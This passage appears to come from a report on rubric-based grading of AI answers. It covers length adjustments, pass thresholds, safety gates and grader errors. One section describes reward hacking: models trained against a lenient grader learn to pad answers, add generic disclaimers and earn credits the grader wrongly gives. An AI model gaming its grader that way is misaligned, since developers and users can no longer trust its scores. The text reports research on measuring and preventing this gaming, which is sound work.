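However, it also marked claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers as unsupported. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, so deducting points for them automatically would be risky. Fact-checking also takes a lot of work because every claim needs its own search and verdict. Answers with a wrong dose or threshold contained about 36 claims each, more than three times the number of criteria in an average HealthBench rubric. It makes more sense to use fact-checking to choose claims for an expert to review, or to report the number of unsupported claims beside the rubric score. Developers of a benchmark without such a check should at least disclose that, as Patel and colleagues do when they acknowledge that BusinessCaseBench ignores false statements outside its checklist.

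Experts can also revise a rubric after reading new answers, which Lee and colleagues suggest but don't test. This is the most direct remedy for unforeseen correct answers, because the experts can see what the rubric wrongly excludes. But they then have to keep reading answers, which reduces the saving from automated grading.

Revision also changes what the score measures. If the baker adds a 6-point criterion for baking soda, the maximum rises from 10 to 16, and a previously perfect answer about yeast drops from 1.0 to 0.63. Letting the existing criterion accept either explanation would be better. In both cases, the grader must re-mark every saved answer before anyone can compare old and new results. If the experts read answers from only a few models, the new penalties will mostly cover those models' mistakes, so the sample should include every model in the comparison.

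Adding criteria can't make automated grading catch every problem the scientists found in the research papers, either. Of their 73 criticisms about quality and impact, the automated grading missed 38. For 18 of these, no criterion covered the criticism, so a new one might have helped. For the other 20, a relevant criterion existed, but the grader's verdict differed from the scientist's.

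## Can a model raise its score without giving a better answer?

Longer answers tend to get higher rubric scores because most points reward an answer for including something, and each added sentence is another chance to do that. The bread answer that scored 0.3 would rightly rise to 0.7 if the model added that gluten traps the gas. But the model answers without access to the baker's list of facts, so its safest strategy is to mention kneading, warmth, types of flour and the history of sourdough as well. These additions don't lower the score, although they make the explanation harder to find.

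Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had two models answer 406 clinical questions concisely, normally and in detail. Scores rose by about 5.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters. The median answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two models, grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, which at that rate adds about 8 points. The answers were in Chinese, where a character carries more meaning than an English letter, so the rate doesn't transfer to English. The extra points may have been deserved, because asking for detail changes what an answer contains as well as its length.

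### HealthBench Professional's length adjustment

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 tasks for clinicians, corrects scores for answer length. The tasks come from physicians' conversations with a chat assistant, and in about a third of them the physician was trying to make the assistant fail. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) lists comparison scores of 0.437 for answers written by physicians, 0.481 for GPT-5.4 and 0.590 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

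The adjustment applies to each answer:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000), with c = 0.0000294

An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the reference length and loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100. An answer of 1,000 characters gains about 3 points. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty answer a score of 0.059.

The length adjustment does little to discourage adding sentences that might meet a criterion. A sentence of 100 characters lowers the score by 0.003. If the rubric has 20 positive points and the sentence might earn 5 of them, it could add 0.25, so including it raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above 1.2 percent. The adjustment works better for comparing models whose answers differ in length by thousands of characters.

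In such cases it can change the ranking. In November 2026, the South Korean company NAVER presented KMed-31B, a medical model it had trained from Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its developers compared it with other models on HealthBench Professional and on HealthBench Hard, where they used a larger c of 0.0000784. GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering.

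| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

After the adjustment, KMed-31B falls from first place to third on Hard, where its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5. The adjustment also shrinks KMed-31B's lead over the model it was trained from, from 18.9 points to 6.8 on Hard and from 12.3 to 8.9 on Professional.

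The result on Hard depends heavily on c. With the smaller value from HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 39.6, Claude Opus 5 35.9 and KMed-31B 35.6. KMed-31B would still be third, but 4 points behind the leader instead of 16. Anyone who publishes an adjusted score should therefore also give the unadjusted score and the average length, so that readers can recalculate it with another value of c.

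Length adjustment often changes much less. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the scores of ten models using the slope they had measured on two of them. The ranking stayed the same on 365 questions based on real laboratory reports and changed slightly on 852 simpler cases, where Kimi K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place.

### When shorter answers lose something

Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for TietAI, object that a length penalty can make answers omit content a clinician needs. The company's medical system, MDIA, combines several AI agents. On HealthBench Professional, its answers averaged 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the shortest answers' low scores to missing content.

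That is plausible, but the three groups contain answers to different questions. Some of the short answers may have been refusals, or answers to tasks the system did badly on for other reasons.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco ran a better test by telling the system to stay within 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and with GPT-5.4 as the grader the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. The length adjustment alone adds 0.047 for cutting 1,594 characters. If both scores include the adjustment, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco imply, the shorter answers must have scored about 0.036 lower on the rubric itself. Despite the instruction, the system apparently cut some content that the physicians had asked for. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659 according to the results table, though a footnote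 gives the two figures in the opposite order.

### Training on rubric scores

A model can learn much more effective ways to gain points if developers train it on rubric scores. In reinforcement learning, the rubric score becomes the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grading mistake that adds a little noise to an evaluation is more serious in training, because the model can learn to write answers that cause it. Raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

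To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each field, they did one run with a weak training grader, GPT-4o mini, and another with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping everything else the same.

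A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided reference verdicts but had no influence on training. Before training, the researchers compared both graders' verdicts on the model's answers with the panel's majority verdicts.

| Training grader and field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly marks as met | Wrongly marks as not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
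| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the last two columns false positive and false negative rates, but each row adds up to 100 percent, so these are shares of all verdicts, not the false credit and missed credit rates used in earlier sections. If the answers truly met 30 percent of the medical criteria, roughly the untrained model's level, GPT-4o mini's false credit rate would be 10.3 ÷ 70, or 15 percent, and its missed credit rate would be 6.8 ÷ 30, or 23 percent.

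### Credits that the panel rejected

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 test prompts in its field. They identified the criteria that the training grader marked as met for the first time since the previous check. Then they calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
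|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the model's newly gained points were for things that no panel member could find in its answers. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise.

Some new credits are ordinary grading mistakes, so the starting figure of 39 percent isn't itself evidence of hacking. The share of new credits that are wrong can also grow just because there are fewer real improvements. If 40 new credits are wrong and 60 are right, the share is 40 percent. If the right ones fall to 20 and the wrong ones stay at 40, it rises to 67 percent.

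In the medical run, GPT-4o mini's scores for the model kept rising to the end, or nearly to the end, while the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway and then slipped to 0.36. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

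Ordinary validation would have given little sign of such a large difference. Measured against about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, GPT-4o mini had a macro F1 of 76.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b had 80.2 percent, about the same as the panel members. A grader that looks only slightly worse on a fixed set of answers can be much easier to exploit in training. The panel also does not always agree with experts, so some of the credits it rejected may have been right.

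A panel of three large models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no grader. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns what rubrics require. It tracked the panel's scores in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

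### Three ways to earn credit wrongly

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 described the training grader's mistake in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below adapt the three kinds of mistake to the question about bread.

| The grader's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | Explains that yeast makes gas and that gluten traps it | An explanation of yeast only |
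| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | States that salt slows yeast | Advice to go easy on the salt |
| Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | Explains that gluten traps the gas | A remark that gluten makes bread chewy |

The weak grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Language models sorted the mistakes, so these proportions are approximate.

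Most mistakes of the first kind involved a criterion that required both A and B when the answer had only one. The grading prompt already included an instruction to mark a criterion as met only if every part was met. Writing A and B as separate criteria would prevent many of these mistakes more reliably than that instruction did. The other two kinds can occur even when a criterion has only one part.

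### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A better grader can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. Their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

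| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Part of this reversal comes from the instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric listed conciseness among five qualities to rate and instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. The rubrics rarely covered either point. No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show that doctors or patients would prefer the shorter answers. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of preference.

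To explain the reversal, the researchers had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for these prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something accounted for 90.2 percent of the points, and those that check for errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6 percent. Training raised the share of points earned on the first group from 27.6 to 42.5 percent and slightly lowered it on the second, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers, and a model can attach the same disclaimer to almost any answer. The share for specific factual statements, which require the relevant knowledge, rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

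The claim that this imbalance causes worse answers rests on correlations. Among answers to the same prompt, those that earned more of the points for including things tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). There was almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false, so the number of false claims seems to have risen mainly because the answers made more claims. A direct test would require training one model on rubrics with few penalties and another on the same rubrics with many. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this test but didn't run it. Their comparison of weak and strong graders is better evidence of a cause because only the grader changed, but each setup had just one training run.

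The researchers also repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the reversal was much weaker. Judging without rubrics, the panel's majority preferred the untrained model in 57 percent of the pairs that weren't ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5 percent of the points concern errors or unwanted content. But those rubrics weren't used in the training or shown to the judges in this test. The decline was more likely smaller because the trained model gave less inflated answers to these prompts.

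### Missing penalties or added points?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same kind of reversal but attributes it to the way points add up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which concern critical behaviours such as clear emergency referrals. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

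The study then tested changes one at a time. Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not change the score on the consensus criteria, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Grouping the same criteria and giving points only for complete groups recovered a third of the loss. Having the grader give one overall mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40 percent.

This is stronger evidence about causes than the correlations from Scale AI, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. But most of the loss remained. Even the researchers' method, which also adds to each group a condition that cancels the group's points, reached only 36.8, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Missing penalties could account for some of the rest, so the two explanations are compatible.

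KMed-31B's developers also compared added points with one overall mark as the reward, in a version of the model that reasons before answering.

| Reward in training | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added up | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Adding up points gave higher scores than using an overall mark, but it also made the answers about twice as long, and it was clearly worse after adjusting for length. The developers chose the overall mark. They suggest that it stops rising once an answer seems good enough, whereas with added points, meeting any remaining criterion still raises the score.

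Overall marks don't keep answers short by themselves. Liu and colleagues used them throughout, and their small Qwen model's answers still grew from an average of 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742, depending on the training grader. With GPT-4o mini as that grader, adding an explicit length penalty during training cut the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. At least in that run, the extra text had not raised the score. However, the test cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of the longer ones.

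The damage also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models acted as judges, comparing answers from models with and without rubric training. Neither judge saw a rubric. In medicine, one preferred the untrained model in 66 percent of pairs and the other in 94 percent. In creative and practical writing, both chose the trained model almost every time. In science, one chose the untrained model in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent. Rubric training can therefore improve answers, but a single judge without a rubric can't reliably show whether it has.

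### Scores of models trained on similar rubrics

A lenient grader tends to raise the scores of all the models compared, but training on rubrics raises only the scores of the models trained this way, so it can change their rank even when the grader makes no mistakes.

One of Scale AI's results suggests how much a model could gain from knowing a rubric's criteria. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.25 on the medical prompts, but 0.75 when its instructions included each prompt's rubric. Training never raised its score above 0.38. Many criteria state the required fact, so the model could copy some of its answers from the rubric. But a model needs no new medical knowledge to add disclaimers, change its formatting or choose different topics, and it can learn from one set of rubrics that these changes will probably earn points under others too. If a benchmark's own rubrics end up in a model's training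 data, the model's score could rise much further.

A high score from such a model is still good evidence that its answers contain more of what rubric writers ask for. The version of KMed-31B that doesn't reason first had typically mixed results on HealthBench Hard. Its score rose by 24 points for completeness and 27 for context awareness, but only 9 for accuracy, and it fell by 3 for communication quality. Some of the improvement is probably real progress, because its developers trained it on conversations in which the user had left out important information. On four multiple-choice medical tests, its scores rose by at most 2.5 points.

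Before ranking a model trained on rubrics above one that wasn't, an evaluator should compare the lengths of their answers and have experts judge a sample without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. The evaluator should also use a different grader model from the one used in training. Otherwise, any grading errors the trained model has learned to exploit will raise its score again.

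## When should partial points count as a success?

A rubric score gives credit for parts of an answer, but some answers are useful only as a whole. A bread recipe with the right flour, kneading and oven temperature but no yeast might meet nine of ten criteria, but the bread won't rise. Some evaluators therefore convert points into a pass or a fail. A pass rate is also easier to explain to a policymaker than an average number of points, if it's clear what a pass means.

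Evaluators use three main rules. A *threshold* passes every answer that reaches a set score. A *gate* gives an answer zero if it contains a serious fault, whatever else it earns. A *full pass* requires an answer to meet every positive criterion and avoid every listed fault. The table applies them to the insulin rubric, with a threshold of 0.7 and a gate for invented clinical information.

| Answer | S ÷ P | Threshold | Score with gate | Full pass |
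|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything, no faults | 1 | Pass | 1 | Yes |
| Meets everything, too technical | 20/22 = 0.91 | Pass | 0.91 | No |
| Omits the advice to ask a professional | 18/22 = 0.82 | Pass | 0.82 | No |
| Meets everything, invents a test result | 14/22 = 0.64 | Fail | 0 | No |

The answer with the invented test result narrowly misses the threshold. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 8, it would score 0.77 and pass, so a threshold alone doesn't guarantee that passing answers are safe. A gate doesn't determine which of the remaining answers are good enough, so an evaluator who wants both safety and quality has to combine it with a threshold.

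### Seven points out of ten

OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 published research problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Every problem has a 10-point rubric. The grader, GPT-5, reads the whole rubric and returns the total, and an attempt succeeds if it earns at least 7 points. Each model's result is an average over 30 trials. GPT-5.2, the best model in the original test, succeeded 25 percent of the time.

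The threshold applies to each attempt before any averaging. If a model earns 5 points on one attempt and 9 on another, its success rate is 50 percent. Averaging the points first would give 7, which would count as a success.

The scientists who wrote the problems had to calibrate them so that 7 or 8 points meant a successful solution. But the total doesn't show which points are missing. In one sample chemistry rubric, items are worth 1 point each, with half a point for a vaguer answer. If there are ten such items, an answer can pass with 7 points by covering seven topics fully and ignoring three, or four fully and six vaguely. A chemist might accept only one of these as a solution.

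Wang and colleagues call their success rates accuracies, although the rates depend on the chosen points threshold. They note that others could use a different threshold or the average number of points.

### How little the mean reveals about passes

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the mean is u and the threshold is t. What share p of the answers passes?

- The share is highest when passing answers score exactly t and failing ones score 0. The mean is then p × t, so p can't exceed u ÷ t.
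- The share is lowest when passing answers score 1 and failing ones score just under t. The mean is then almost p + (1 − p) × t, so p can't be below (u − t) ÷ (1 − t).

The pass share therefore lies between max(0, (u − t) ÷ (1 − t)) and min(1, u ÷ t).

| Mean score | Pass share with a threshold of 0.5 | Pass share with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0–80% | 0–57% |
| 0.6 | 20–100% | 0–86% |
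| 0.8 | 60–100% | 33–100% |

If scores can't fall below zero, a mean score of 0.6 is compatible with a pass rate anywhere from 0 to 86 percent at a threshold of 0.7. No answer passes if they all score 0.6, but 86 percent pass if six out of seven score 0.7 and the seventh scores 0. If penalties can push scores as low as −0.45, the worst possible result on the insulin rubric, up to 91 percent could pass.

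In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the criteria on average. If passing a task requires a score of at least 0.7, an agent with that average could have passed anywhere from 0 to 11 of the 20 tasks. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. An agent can therefore earn many points without making the decision the task is about.

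It is just as hard to infer a mean score from a pass rate. GPT-5.2's 25 percent pass rate on FrontierScience is consistent with an average anywhere from 1.75 to almost 7.75 points out of 10.

Mean score and pass rate can also rank models differently. If one model always scores 0.65 and another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, the first has the higher mean. But with a passing threshold of 0.7, the first never passes, while the second passes half the time. Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who can check the answers and discard the bad ones may prefer the second model.

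Pass rates can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the pass mark is 0.7. Raising the mean score from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the pass rate near zero, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the pass rate from 16 to 50 percent.

The simplest remedy is to publish the share of answers that pass at each of several thresholds. The mean score is the average of this share over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If two answers score 0.4 and 0.8, both pass at thresholds up to 0.4, and only one passes at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8. The average share is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as the mean score.

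### Passing every criterion

A model with a high average score may still get full marks on only a minority of its answers. If a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 90 percent per criterion, it meets them all about 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 82 percent.

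Real failures aren't independent. A model that meets 95 percent of the criteria could get a full pass on 95 percent of its answers if all its failures are in the other 5 percent, or on none of them if every answer misses exactly one criterion.

Counting an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion avoids some problems with points. Weights no longer matter, and neither does whether a rubric lists two requirements together or separately, because an answer needs both. But missing a trivial criterion then fails an answer just as missing the most important one does. Requiring a full pass makes sense when each criterion is essential, as in a short list of safety checks, but much less sense for a long rubric that includes matters of style.

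A strict success measure can also hide smaller effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. Models from around mid-2025 produced no statistically significant gain in the share of beginners who completed all three core tasks. There were signs of a modest benefit on individual tasks, such as needing fewer attempts. Active Site reasonably concludes that a large effect on overall success is unlikely, but the trial could easily miss a small one if few people complete all three tasks.

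### Zero for a dangerous error

In their November 2026 clinical benchmark, Zhao and colleagues give an answer no points if it makes any listed safety-critical error, such as altering a laboratory value, misusing a diagnostic threshold or treating a test that nobody performed as if it had a result. Other answers keep their partial scores. The length adjustment doesn't change these zeros, so a dangerous answer can't regain points by being short.

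A gate suits faults that no other merit can make up for. DRACO's 500-point penalties have much the same effect, because its scores cannot go below zero. But a gate treats every listed error as equally bad and gives a dangerous answer the same score as a useless one. Zhao and colleagues therefore report a separate safety score, equal to 1 minus the share of penalty points that the answers triggered.

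On the 365 questions based on real laboratory reports, that safety score averaged 0.955 for the ten models. Each question has about two safety criteria, so if all penalties were equally large, at most about 9 percent of answers would have been set to zero. The models' main scores on these questions, 0.182 to 0.447, were therefore low mostly because the answers missed ordinary points.

When a gate gives zero to any answer that fails a safety criterion, an answer loses all its points if the grader wrongly fails it on one. A wrong verdict on an ordinary criterion loses only that criterion's points. If a grader wrongly reports an error on 5 percent of safety criteria and a question has two of them, about 10 percent of safe answers will get zero. In the benchmark for military planners, the grader reported the most heavily penalised mistakes five times as often as the planners did. A gate based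 on those verdicts would have given zero to many briefs that the planners would have passed.

The clinical grader did much better, with a macro F1 of 0.906 for safety-critical errors. Of the six kinds of criteria, this was the only one where it did worse than the physicians, who averaged 0.930 when each was compared with colleagues. Dangerous errors were rare in the sample, so the difference is within the margin of error. Since few answers fail at the gate, experts could review every one that does. They would also need to check a sample of the answers that pass, because a missed error leaves a dangerous answer with all its points.

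### AISI's Long-Form Tasks

An early method from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), dating from late 2024, combined a threshold with a strict sequence of requirements. AISI wanted to know whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The most direct test is to give people a task with and without a model's help, but such studies are slow and expensive. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a cheaper substitute, in which a model writes complete instructions and a grader marks them. In one task, the model must explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. Good answers should be longer than 3,000 tokens.

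The grader gives an *end-to-end score* from 0 to 10. Each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it. The grader starts at the lowest level, stops at the first requirement the answer fails, and returns the last level the answer completed. The score is meant to reflect how likely the instructions are to work, with 10 meaning almost certain success. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential, and Pencharz and colleagues call an answer that scores 5 or more "feasible".

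On this scale, later strengths can't make up for an early gap. If a model has an independent 90 percent chance of clearing each level, it reaches level 5 in 59 percent of attempts and level 10 in 35 percent. But the score doesn't reflect anything after the first failure. Two answers that omit the same component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8.

The grader therefore also awards *partial credits*. It combines the requirements from all levels into one list, assigns each 1 to 4 points based on its importance and difficulty, and reports the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. The recipe without yeast would get a low end-to-end score but high partial credits. Reporting both scores shows whether a model fails because its answers meet few requirements or because they miss one essential step.

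AISI ran the grader ten times on each answer and took the median. On the petunia task, the grader judged 86 percent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible, and 61 percent of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Human experts then marked a sample of the answers that the grader had called feasible, and downgraded more than 70 percent of those they marked. The standard procedure was to give five randomly chosen answers per task to two experts.

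The grader was often more lenient than the experts about the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required an answer to name the vector, but many answers mentioned only a generic one, and the grader still gave them credit. The experts followed the rubric closely, so the difference didn't come from higher standards of their own. Taking the median of ten gradings didn't correct the grader's leniency.

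The result casts serious doubt on the 86 percent figure but doesn't provide a corrected one. A downgraded answer may still have scored 5 or more. The experts also saw only answers that had passed, so they could find false passes but not false failures. A sample of both passing and failing answers would have allowed an estimate of the true pass rate.

It's also unclear whether the experts' stricter scores better predicted success in a laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes much difference. If it does, the rubric should state that a generic vector is wrong, and otherwise it should drop the requirement. They found it hard to foresee such problems before reading the answers.

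AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* still uses a 10-point feasibility rubric with a threshold of 5, but now uses two grading models. AISI also tried selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores, and it reports that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The laboratory tests are better evidence than more grading because they test what the score is supposed to predict. But success with selected protocols doesn't show what share of all passing protocols would work.

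The same report describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (95 percent interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the other group would be 54 percent, making them 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times.

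In 2025 AISI also published a statistical framework for checking graders, but as of late November 2026 its blog had no newer account of the long-form method. Some of its recent biology work tests agents instead of written instructions. For example, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) measures whether agents can re-create specialised software from limited information.

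### Choosing the line

FrontierScience and AISI both based their thresholds for success on the judgment of experts who helped write the rubrics. Pencharz and colleagues list this as a weakness, because only a few experts decided which requirements were essential and where feasibility began. A larger group might have chosen different thresholds.

A more direct method is to have other experts read a sample of answers and decide, without seeing the points, whether each is good enough to use. The evaluator then looks for the threshold score that best separates the acceptable answers from the rest. If many acceptable answers score 5 and many unacceptable ones score 8, no threshold will work well, and the rubric needs revision.

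Scoring answers written by experts is another useful check, which neither FrontierScience nor AISI's original method included. On HealthBench Professional, physicians' own answers averaged 0.437, so a threshold of 0.7 would probably fail most of them. That threshold might still suit a test of exceptional thoroughness, but it couldn't be described as the level of a competent doctor.

The right threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. Someone screening models for dangerous abilities may prefer a low threshold, because missing a workable protocol is worse than reviewing a useless one. Someone deciding whether patients can rely on a model's advice should prefer a high threshold.

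An evaluator can't simply reuse a threshold with another rubric or formula. On the insulin rubric, a score of 0.7 under S ÷ P equals 0.79 on the full-range scale. An evaluator who switched from S ÷ P to the full-range scale and kept the threshold at 0.7 would pass answers that had failed before.

### Grader mistakes near the line

A small change in a grader's leniency can change the pass rate a lot. Suppose the answers' true scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, 16 percent of answers should pass. A grader that adds 0.05 to every score raises the mean only to 0.65 but nearly doubles the pass rate, to 31 percent.

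Random grading errors can also shift the pass rate, even though they leave the mean score unchanged. Suppose the pass mark is 0.70, 100 answers truly score 0.65, 20 truly score 0.75, and the grader's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.12. About 34 of the weaker answers will pass and about 7 of the better ones will fail, so the grader will pass about 47 answers instead of 20. Random errors therefore tend to inflate the pass rate on hard benchmarks, where more answers lie just below the pass mark than just above it.

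Requiring a full pass can be too strict, because a single grading error can fail an answer that meets every criterion. If an answer meets all 20 criteria but the grader has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each one, the answer gets a full pass in about 36 percent of gradings.

Repeating the grading reduces the random part of these errors, and it helps most with answers close to the pass mark. In the example above, an answer that truly scores 0.9 has about a 5 percent chance of failing, compared with 34 percent for one at 0.75. Expert review is also most useful for answers that just passed or just failed.

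## When can a rubric score be compared with accuracy?

Accuracy is the average of question scores that are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most published rubric scores instead average the fraction of points earned on each question, which can be any value up to 1 and is sometimes negative. A pass threshold turns rubric points into successes and failures, so the share of successes has the same form as accuracy.

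The average rubric score is guaranteed to equal accuracy only if each rubric has only one criterion, and that criterion decides whether the answer is correct. For example, if the only criterion for "What is the capital of France?" is "Names Paris", every answer scores 1 or 0, and the average over many such questions is accuracy.

A rubric score can differ from accuracy when the rubrics award points for anything besides a correct answer. Suppose each of 100 questions has a decisive criterion worth 6 points, met only by a correct answer, and two minor criteria worth 2 points each. A model that answers half of the questions correctly has an accuracy of 0.50. If it always meets the minor criteria, its rubric score is (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.4) ÷ 100 = 0.70. If it never meets them, its score is 0.30.

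Papers often put both kinds of number on the same scale. *InclusionMed* reports results on five medical benchmarks from 0 to 100, but a score of 50 means something different on each:

| Benchmark | What a score of 50 means |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Answers averaged half of the points, after the length adjustment |
| ALE-CLI, health and medicine | Attempts averaged half of the available credit |
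| PhysicianBench | Half of the cases passed every checkpoint |
| CHI-Bench | Half of the runs passed both the workflow checks and the rubric checks |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | The grader called half of the English-language cases perfect |

FrontierScience has the same problem within one benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 25 percent on the research problems and 77 percent on a set of olympiad problems, which have short answers. The research problems may well be harder, but the size of the gap also depends on the threshold of 7 rubric points, which applies only to them.

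### What has to match

The most important consideration is the unit being scored. In a test of short questions, the model sees every question it is marked on, but in a rubric test it sees one broad question and has to guess the criteria. A model that knows gluten traps gas will say so if asked about gluten, but if it leaves gluten out of a general answer about bread, it loses the 4 points a baker's rubric gives for it. Meeting 70 percent of the criteria is therefore not equivalent to answering 70 percent of questions correctly, even if both cover the same facts.

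The *floor* is the score a model can get with no relevant ability. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets 25 percent on average. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. This correction for guessing has the same form as the correction for a grader's errors, because a lucky guess is a kind of false credit.

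Correcting for guessing can change a comparison a lot. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Wang and colleagues cite scores of 39 percent for GPT-4, 70 percent for human experts and 92 percent for GPT-5.2. After the correction, these become 19, 60 and 89 percent, so GPT-4's score falls from more than half of the experts' score to less than a third.

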